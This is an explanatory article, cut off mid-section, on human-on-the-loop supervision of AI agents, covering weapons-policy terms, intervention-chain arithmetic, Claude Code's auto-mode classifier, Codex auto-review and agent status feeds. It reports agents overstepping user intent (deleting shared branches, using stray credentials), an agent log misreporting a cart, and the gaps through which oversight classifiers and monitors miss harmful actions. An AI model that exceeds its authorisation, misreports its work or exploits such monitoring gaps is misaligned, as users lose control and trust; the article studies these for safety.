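# Human-on-the-Loop Operation of AI: Status Feeds, Stop Controls and Over-Trust

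## What it means for a human to be on the loop

In human-on-the-loop operation, an automated system acts without waiting for anyone's approval, while a person, the supervisor, can watch it and step in. Aircraft autopilots, factory lines and some air-defence guns have worked this way for decades. This now matters for AI because of agents, AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A programmer who sets an agent to work on a code base and keeps its activity window open on a second screen is on the loop. So is a service manager who follows a dozen AI-run customer chats and can take over any of them.

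With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve its next action. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene while the system acts. The "loop" in these terms, and in "on the loop", is the control loop of engineering, in which a machine senses its surroundings, acts on them and senses the result, as a thermostat does with a heater.

People use the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" loosely, but they differ mostly in what happens if the person does nothing, and whether an objection would change that. When a person is in the loop, the action doesn't proceed unless they approve it. When they are on the loop, it proceeds unless they object, and when they are out of the loop, it proceeds even if they object. These terms don't describe how attentive the person is or how much they understand.

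### Supervisory control and the ten levels

The engineering idea behind human-on-the-loop operation is supervisory control, in which a computer handles short stretches of work by itself while a person monitors it, reprograms it from time to time and takes over when necessary. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), the classic account of the idea, reviewed how a person and a computer might divide undersea work. At the time, divers were working close to the limits of safe depth, robots that could do the work alone did not exist, and remote-controlled arms were clumsy compared with a human hand.

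In a manipulator system that T. L. Brooks was developing at MIT in 1978, the operator was on the loop and had a stop control. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded a series of commands: grasp the nut, turn it half a circle, pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, and the program went back for another turn. The operator could interrupt by pulling on the control stick or by pressing a stop button, which halted all motion until the operator gave a further signal. If the operator did nothing, the arm carried on turning.

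Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, instead of the common division of systems into automated and not automated. At level 1 the human does everything, and at levels 2 to 4 the computer only suggests. At level 8 the computer acts and informs the human only on request, and at level 10 it ignores the human. The boundary between being in the loop and being on the loop falls in the middle of the scale. The table follows the wording in SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, and adds the silence test.

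| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves | The action never happens | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts | The action runs when the time is up | On the loop |
| 7 | Chooses, acts and then always informs the human | The action has already run | On the loop for whatever comes next |

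At level 7, the supervisor learns of each action too late to stop it. But an agent takes hundreds of actions in a row, so a report on one action may give the supervisor a chance to prevent the next.

The scale was never meant to help designers choose a level, though critics complained that it didn't. A more serious weakness is that it has only one dimension, so any increase in automation looks like a loss of human control. Yet a faster stop button gives the supervisor more control without changing the automation.

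### How the weapons debate spread the three terms

Military planners were already using the phrase "on the loop" when *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, brought the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" to a wider public. The two groups wanted a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, so they needed to define which weapons those were. In their definition, an in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. The groups added that a weapon with a human on the loop is effectively out of the loop when supervision is very limited, and that the ban should cover it.

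The defensive guns and missiles in the same report show that the human's role depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, sends an operator a recommended response, and the operator has to decide almost instantly whether to give the command to fire. The system does not fire without that command, so the human is in the loop, however briefly. Accounts of the American C-RAM, a rapid-fire gun that destroys incoming mortar rounds, conflict. According to a US Army publication, an operator certified the target, which would put the human in the loop. The military analyst Peter W. Singer described an operator with only a veto and half a second to use it, which is on the loop at level 6. The operator of Germany's Mantis gun only monitored it, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the power to override,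 which being on the loop requires.

Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the Directive's term "semi-autonomous" to in the loop, "human-supervised autonomous" to on the loop, and "autonomous" to out of the loop. The match is imperfect because the Directive's "autonomous" category also includes human-supervised weapons. Its definition, as quoted in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers systems that operators can override but that "can select and engage targets without further human input after activation". Under this definition, an on-the-loop weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon. That fits the silence test rather well, since such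 a weapon does the same thing as an unsupervised one unless the supervisor intervenes.

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons permitted human-supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that were time-critical or came in overwhelming numbers, but barred them from selecting humans as targets. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires an interface that gives operators transparent feedback on system status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The Directive exempts cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon, but designers of civilian agents face the same two needs, which they call the status feed and the stop control. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the Directive within 90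 days and a review every year after that.

Even people close to the policy disagree about whether it requires a human in the loop or on it. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Defense Department policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies piece that predates the 2023 revision. Yet in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a 2026 NOTUS news report, a Defense Department official said the Directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. The 2023 text calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person on the loop, who has a veto, might meet that standard.

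The label used to market a system can also differ from how people operate it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to engage each potential target. If that account is right, this procedural requirement puts the operator in the loop without changing what the drone can do.

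By the time people applied these terms to AI agents, the terms had gained other meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three sources. In aviation it meant a person who must prevent unintended harm, in weapons policy a person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning a person whose feedback trains the model. Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, use it for software that works alone until its confidence is low, then hands over to a human. Their example is a ServiceNow chatbot that transfers a conversation when its confidence in what the customer wants drops below a threshold, typically around 60%. Under the silence test, a human is in the loop below that threshold, because the case waits for them. Above it the chatbot finishes the job,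 so any human is on the loop if they can intervene and out of it if they can't.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent announces an action and runs it after 30 seconds unless the user objects. The announcement looks like a request for approval, but the user is on the loop because the action runs if they do nothing. The usefulness of the 30-second window depends on how often the user checks the screen. A user who glances at it once every ten minutes will catch about one window in twenty, and if the user is away, the window only delays the action.

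A permission prompt halts the agent until a person approves or rejects one action. Mitchell and colleagues describe the habit of approving these prompts unread as approval fatigue. Even if everyone does this, the human is still formally in the loop, because nothing happens until someone clicks. It seems cleaner to keep that label and judge the quality of the supervision separately than to borrow the proviso from the weapons debate and call the human effectively out of the loop, because the agent still stops when the person goes home.

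Someone who reads an agent's log the next morning was out of the loop for anything the agent finished overnight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) still counts this reading as oversight, of a kind it calls systemic. Systemic oversight uses records gathered over days or weeks to prevent future harm by retraining or redesigning the system, whereas real-time oversight halts or overrides a single output before it does damage. Whether the reader is on the loop also depends on how quickly the harm happens. The reader cannot stop a disastrous email the agent sent at two in the morning, but if the agent has been overwriting an archive and needs three more days to finish, the reader can still intervene and is on the loop for everything that remains.

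The supervisor who is asleep with a pager by the bed is the hardest to classify. They count as on the loop if they can intervene, whether or not they are watching at that moment. To intervene, they need an alarm that detects the problem and sets off the pager; without one, they are out of the loop until morning. The harm also has to take longer than waking up, logging in and working out what is going on. If all that takes fifteen minutes, the supervisor is on the loop for a cloud-computing bill that climbs through the night, but not for a database that the agent deletes in four seconds.

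So the terms apply to a particular action at a particular time. One agent can be in all three arrangements on the same night, which is why a buyer doesn't learn much from being told that a product "has a human on the loop".

### The intervention chain

Having the power to step in prevents nothing by itself. Gaube and colleagues point out that a person can intervene only with both the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and the control to carry it out. Laid out in order, the requirements form an intervention chain:

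1. The problem shows up somewhere the supervisor can see it.
2. The supervisor notices it.
3. The supervisor understands what it means.
4. The supervisor issues a stop.
5. The stop takes effect before the harm does.

Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Take 100 problems that would each cause harm, and assume that all of them reach the screen. The supervisor notices a problem with probability 0.8, which leaves 80. The supervisor understands a noticed problem with probability 0.7, which leaves 56. They act on an understood problem with probability 0.9, which leaves about 50, and the stop works in time with probability 0.6:

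0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.30

About 70 of the 100 harms still happen, even though three of the four figures look good on their own. If the display shows only nine in ten problems, the number of harms prevented falls from about 30 to 27.

Each figure is conditional on the step before. The 0.7 is the share of *noticed* problems that the supervisor understands, and the 0.6 is the share of *issued* stops that arrive in time. Rates from separate laboratory tests of noticing and understanding therefore can't simply be multiplied. Suppose half of an agent's problems are glaring, and the supervisor notices and understands all of them. The other half are subtle, and the supervisor notices 60% of them and understands 40%, whether they spot the problem themselves or a colleague points it out. The average rates across all problems are 80% for noticing and 70% for understanding, which multiply to 56%.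 But the supervisor both notices and understands 62% of problems, because the noticed problems are disproportionately the easy ones.

The result can never exceed the lowest figure. If the stop worked in time in only 60% of cases, 40 harms in 100 would still get through even with perfect vigilance and understanding. In the example, raising the willingness to act from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts the total from 30% to 34%, while raising the stop's success rate from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts it to 45%. To prevent 90% of harms with four equally good steps, each step has to succeed more than 97% of the time.

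The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison with approval in advance. A permission prompt appears before the action starts, so nobody has to stop the action in time. The 0.6 therefore becomes 1, and the total rises to about 50%. But if people get used to approving prompts without reading them, and their chance of noticing a problem falls from 0.8 to below 0.48, the prompt prevents fewer harms than the on-the-loop arrangement did. Whether it falls that far in practice is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from one workplace to another.

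### What the arrangement gains and gives up

Speed is the obvious gain from not requiring approval for each action. An agent that takes 200 actions and waits 15 seconds for each approval spends 50 minutes waiting, even when the person answers promptly. Speed matters even more in missile defence, where the Mantis gun can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target and a slow human decision would come too late.

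The other gain is that one person can cover many systems, though nobody has settled how many. In 2013, Human Rights Watch asked whether a single operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons could meet the Directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment. The standard still has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

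Human-on-the-loop operation gives up a safe default. If a person in the loop is distracted or absent, the agent waits for approval, but an agent with a person on the loop keeps acting unsupervised. Wulf and colleagues judge that mandatory approval takes the most mental effort per item, while supervising on the loop takes moderate but continuous vigilance, which is hard to sustain if the system is nearly always right. They inferred this from the public material of three software vendors and did not measure it.

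On-the-loop oversight also exposes the supervisor to blame. The EU's AI Act and similar rules call for human oversight of high-risk systems, and an organisation can respond by naming a supervisor. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. In the worked example, the named supervisor would answer for all 100 harms despite having had a realistic chance of stopping only about 30.

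## From approving each action to supervising a running agent

Coding agents began with a human in the loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a software project's files and runs shell commands, which can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. At first it asked the user before almost every edit and command. By November 2026, it started most new sessions with the user on the loop. Actions ran unless a second AI model blocked them, and the user could watch and interrupt. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that people had largely stopped reading permission prompts, and that the second model caught many more dangerous commands than people did.

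### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the version released in spring 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading what they approve. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it handles.

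Claude Code can research a task and write a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they do push back when a question seems worth answering. The comparison is slightly unfair because rejecting a plan often just means asking for a revision, such as a different design, rather than catching a danger. But a plan comes before the work starts and is written in ordinary language, while a prompt interrupts the work to show one command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Permission prompts are about how to do the work, which people have mostly left to Claude.

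Users also changed their settings to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

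OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file let the agent start a second copy of Codex without asking and with that copy's protections off. Many of these users were formally in the loop but had arranged to be asked about very little. A fair comparison would set any replacement for approval prompts against the prompts as people actually use them.

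### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, hands most approvals to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether an action may run. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, it came out on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow a week later. In late November, Anthropic's *Permission modes* listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations using its health-privacy configuration. Users who had already set a different default could keep it.

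Anthropic's incident log supplies an example to follow through the system. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", branches being parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, an action like this goes through the following steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, here the delete command.
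2. The user's permission rules apply. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule lets it run. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
3. If no rule settles the matter, the action runs unchecked if it only reads files or edits them inside the project folder, apart from some protected files and a first read outside the folder.
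4. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including the delete command.
5. If the classifier allows the action, it runs. If the classifier blocks it, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Once the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes.

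The classifier would block the branch deletion at step 5 because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To clear such a block, the user has to name the exact action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example of force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

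In the launch version, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Withholding both leaves the classifier with less context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

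The launch version made decisions in two stages, and the second traded safety for fewer interruptions. The first stage was a fast yes-or-no filter that erred towards blocking. When Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, the filter flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reviewed each flagged action at more length and cut false alarms to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the share of bad actions allowed rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both, or about nine of the 52. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

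While auto mode works normally, the user is on the loop, because actions that pass the checks run if the user does nothing. When the prompts return at step 6, the user is in the loop until they approve an action. A run with nobody attached can't fall back on prompts. The launch version ended such a run at the threshold. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so an agent blocked twenty times overnight continues without alerting anyone.

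Some users keep a human checkpoint for the actions that matter most to them. An "ask" rule for pushing code, for instance, always brings up a prompt. A user can also tell the agent "don't push until I review", and the classifier will enforce that, but only while the message remains in the conversation. The instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space.

### Codex and VS Code

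OpenAI has kept the human in the loop at the edge of the sandbox in which Codex runs. The sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on which files and networks the agent can reach. Inside it, Codex edits files and runs commands without asking. Requests to go outside it go to the user by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The user can turn on an automated reviewer, called Auto-review, to receive these requests instead.

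In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed permission to leave it. With manual approval, Codex would have stopped for the user each time it needed permission. Auto-review approved 713 requests and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked. So in Codex's default mode, the user was already on the loop for about 93% of actions, and the sandbox limited the damage those actions could do.

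The two products also respond differently to repeated refusals. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a circuit breaker that aborts Codex's current stretch of work after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. An unattended Claude Code run continues despite repeated refusals. But Codex has become less strict in another way. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 OpenAI retired the "untrusted" setting, which asked for approval before every command that could change anything, even inside the sandbox.

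Microsoft's code editor VS Code still starts Copilot agent sessions with manual permissions. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* also describes an "assisted" level, in which an AI judge assesses each tool call and the user decides on any the judge doesn't approve. But when the agent works in a separate copy of the project, the editor always allows everything. Manual approval remains in all three products, but it now covers a smaller share of what an agent does.

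Defaults and approval dialogs can also lead users to stop approving each action. A reply in *Run mode not respected*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, confirmed that a pre-ticked box in an approval dialog could switch a user to automated review for all later work. Claude Code adds a "Yes, and switch to auto mode" option to many of its prompts. Some of this shift may therefore reflect the design of the dialogs more than considered trust in the agent.

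### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people answering permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They coded in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands.

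The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be worked out from these figures by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
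| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column suggests that a person would catch few of the commands the classifier misses. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a gain of about half a percentage point. Six additional commands are too few for a precise rate, but those that got past the classifier were apparently hard for people too.

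Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue and fits older research on vigilance. However, Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If some testers worked faster and clicked through more prompts, part of the fall could reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

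Developers at work might do better or worse than 13.6%. They have something to lose and know their own code well enough to recognise a command that doesn't belong, but they have also approved thousands of harmless prompts, and nobody is evaluating them. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study measured attention to a rare event, which is realistic. An absolute rate from paid strangers in a practice environment shouldn't be applied to a bank's engineering team, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the ranking would probably be the same.

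Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

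Anthropic ran these comparisons on its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode beats constant approval but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test of the launch version, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because file edits inside a project skip the classifier. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful review of high-stakes changes.

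The experiment didn't test anyone supervising a running agent, which is its main gap for human-on-the-loop operation. The testers had the easiest possible conditions for intervening, because the agent had halted, the dangerous command was on the screen, and a refusal was certain to take effect in time. They still stopped fewer than 14 in 100 dangerous commands. The imaginary supervisor in the worked example of the intervention chain stopped 30 in 100, but that figure came from invented probabilities. To find the real figure, someone would have to let an agent run in auto mode, allow harmful actions past the classifier, and count how often the supervisor noticed and interrupted in time.

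The result may well differ from 13.6% in either direction. A supervisor who isn't answering prompts all day may have more attention for the overall course of the work, or may open another window and stop looking. If the classifier works, the supervisor also has less to find, and the 116 commands it let through in the experiment are the kind that testers nearly always approved.

### How experienced users supervise

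The closest evidence on people supervising running agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a usage study published in February 2026, before auto mode existed. Among interactive Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

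Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. In this interpretation, people move from being in the loop to being on the loop and still monitor actively.

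Part of that is surely right, because a user has to be present to interrupt. But several other things could raise the interruption rate without anyone watching more closely, and Anthropic acknowledges some of them:

- **Replacement.** A user who rejects a bad action at a prompt doesn't have to interrupt it. Take the prompts away and the same objection becomes an interruption, so a rise from 5% to 9% could come with no increase in the total number of objections.
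- **Harder work.** Experienced users may attempt more difficult tasks, which need more human input however closely anyone is watching.
- **Longer turns.** In Anthropic's later study of expertise, an instruction from a novice set off about five actions on average, and one from an expert about twelve.
- **Different people.** Someone who reached 750 sessions in the five months between sign-up and publication averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been hands-off from the start.

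A rough calculation shows how much the length of turns could matter. If new users gave instructions like novices and experienced users like experts, then over the same number of turns, new users would interrupt 5 times in 500 actions, or once per 100, and experienced users would interrupt 9 times in 1,200 actions, or 0.75 times per 100. Interruptions per turn would nearly double, but interruptions per action would fall by a quarter. This is only an illustration, because experience with Claude Code isn't the same as expertise in the task.

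The reasons users give for interrupting also don't show how often interruptions prevent damage. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, sorted by Claude itself, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Users also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), because they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%), or because they had changed their mind about what they wanted (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but that isn't listed as a separate reason.

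So the study supports the modest conclusion that experienced users still intervene. It can't show how many of the other 91% of turns users watched, or how many harmful actions they missed. Half of all turns lasted under about 45 seconds, and most users were probably still at their desks for those. Supervision is more doubtful in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

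The new default has also changed who is on the loop. At the time of the February study, manual approval was the default, and users switched to automatic approval more often as they gained experience. Since August, a newcomer may start with automatic approval on the first day, without having watched the agent make its typical mistakes. It is not known whether newcomers will interrupt the agent the way the study's experienced users did.

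Customers' accounts suggest that some of them want to watch their agents less. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary. One of the engineer's agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, says of its employees: "They don't have to monitor their agents for hours on end anymore." Anthropic picked these customers to promote auto mode, so they aren't typical, but the manager's remark is hard to reconcile with active monitoring.

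The same customers are more careful when the stakes are high. The Nuro engineer goes back to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's code. At the payroll company Gusto, an engineer working on live infrastructure checks each tool call by hand. This resembles a sensible division of labour, in which the person stays in the loop to approve a few dangerous actions and on the loop to supervise the rest. That division depends on recognising in advance which work is dangerous.

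### When the agent stops itself

A supervisor doesn't have to notice a problem if the agent stops and raises it. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It paused most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses). It also paused to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), request missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%).

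During these agent-initiated pauses, the agent waits if nobody answers, a safe default that on-the-loop supervision lacks. The pauses also direct the supervisor's attention to a particular question instead of requiring them to watch everything. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that the model has some grasp of its own uncertainty. It adds that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and that features such as plan mode may account for some of the pauses.

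Pauses are least useful against confident mistakes. In its engineering account of auto mode, Anthropic describes how an agent may mistake a shared resource for a test one, or use a credential it happened to find. An agent that has misjudged its situation this way has no reason to ask. More questions on hard tasks may therefore not prevent the worst errors. The study didn't measure how often the agent paused before an action that would have done harm.

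Anthropic says auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly relies on them. VS Code's Autopilot goes further and automatically answers questions that would otherwise hold up the agent. The February figures on pauses predate auto mode, so they may overstate how often an agent now stops to consult its supervisor. A supervisor used to being asked questions could easily take the lack of them to mean that all is well.

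## Live status feeds and how many agents one person can follow

When an agent seldom stops to ask, its supervisor relies on the status feed, a live display of what the agent has done, is doing and plans to do. The feed covers the first step of the intervention chain, noticing a problem, because a supervisor can't notice a problem the feed doesn't show. Software produces the feed by logging events, then grouping, summarising and ranking them. This removes detail, much of it deliberately, because the full record is too long to read.

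*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second. An adult reads about 5.3 tokens a second. A supervisor who did nothing but read would therefore get through less than a sixth of one agent's output, or about a twentieth of the output of three.

### From an event to a line on the screen

ParallelPilot is an experimental interface from Microsoft Research for programmers who run several coding agents at once. It is a convenient example because its designers documented every step in how information gets from the agents to the screen.

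The software first has to record what happened. ParallelPilot watches GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, by checking its conversation database for new entries every two seconds. It also keeps the raw records so that a programmer can go back to them. But a log contains only what somebody arranged to capture. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. For one experiment, they had to replace by hand any screenshots the agent had taken before the page loaded. A log of actions also omits whatever the agent failed to do. For example, when users asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, the agent often didn't scroll down to the examples in the appetiser section.

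Logs are least reliable when the agent writes them itself. In one Magentic-UI session, a participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. A record taken from the shop's own page would have exposed the mistake. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, propose that the environment in which an agent runs should generate the activity journal automatically. Such a journal would record only commands and results, so the supervisor would still depend on the agent to explain why it acted, and that explanation may not match the process that led to the action.

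Next, the software groups events. Magentic-UI groups its actions under the steps of its plan, and ParallelPilot links each agent's session to a task on a board. Grouping makes a long log easier to navigate, but the headings don't show whether a step went well or badly.

ParallelPilot then sends new stretches of conversation to GPT-5 mini, a small model chosen for speed, which writes a medium-length memory of the session and a one-line progress note. One line has little room for caveats. "Compared the cost of annual passes with daily tickets" could be a fair summary of a run, yet omit that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. GPT-5 mini can also make its own mistakes, and it will probably repeat the agent's errors if it sees only the agent's account.

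Ranking determines which agent the supervisor looks at first. In ParallelPilot, a larger model searches the raw logs for long inactivity, errors, requests for input and completion messages. The first three make a task's card blink. An agent that works steadily on the wrong database triggers none of them. Long and colleagues acknowledge that these cues may not cover every situation where a person should step in.

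Finally, the screen refreshes about every 2.5 seconds. Together with the two-second check of the database, this can put the display 4.5 seconds behind the agent, plus the time the models take to write. The delay is harmless when an agent is waiting for an answer, but too long for the agent in the earlier example that deletes a database in four seconds.

### AgentGUI: one run at four levels of detail

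Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, avoid committing to one level of detail by showing the same run in several ways. Their interface, built at ETH Zürich, draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. For every desk the user can choose between four views of the agent's activity:

- a feed that separates reasoning, tool requests and tool results, so that the eye can skim;
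- a timeline of how long the agent spent on each part of the job;
- a terminal view of the commands it ran;
- a debugging log of every call to the underlying model.

A supervisor might see on the timeline that a job expected to take five minutes has taken forty, then open the terminal view to find out why. If the agent delegates work to helpers, they appear as small figures beside its desk, each with its own records. The supervisor can interrupt the agent with a message in the middle of a turn. Editing the task description is slower, because the agent reads the new version only after the current turn ends.

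To test AgentGUI, Zhao and colleagues recorded four runs of an open-source agent, Hermes, on two research tasks and wrote 14 or 15 questions about each run. Eight participants answered questions about one run in AgentGUI and another in Hermes's own dashboard. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, or 38% less time. If the interfaces were equally fast, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Participants were also more accurate with AgentGUI, answering 93% of questions correctly compared with 80% with the dashboard.

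These results are encouraging for looking things up. The participants knew what they were looking for, and the quiz told them where in the interface to find it. A supervisor on the loop has to think of the question first. The runs were also over, so taking 90 seconds did no harm, but a live agent can do a good deal in that time. Zhao and colleagues list experiments with live human steering as future work.

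AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a model that breaks a task into checkable criteria, looks for evidence in the log and the files, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In a test on an invented patient chart of 98 files, the agent had to produce 15 documents. One audit raised completion for every size of model, from 44% to 78% in the best case, but the scoring program checked only whether the documents existed, not whether their contents were right. The manager's scheduled audits run only while an agent is idle, so they can catch unfinished work but not an action in progress.

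### What people missed in agents' records

Faster lookup would matter less if supervisors still overlooked the errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined this in three studies of Magentic-UI, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. They call the displayed record of steps, reasons and screenshots a *trace*.

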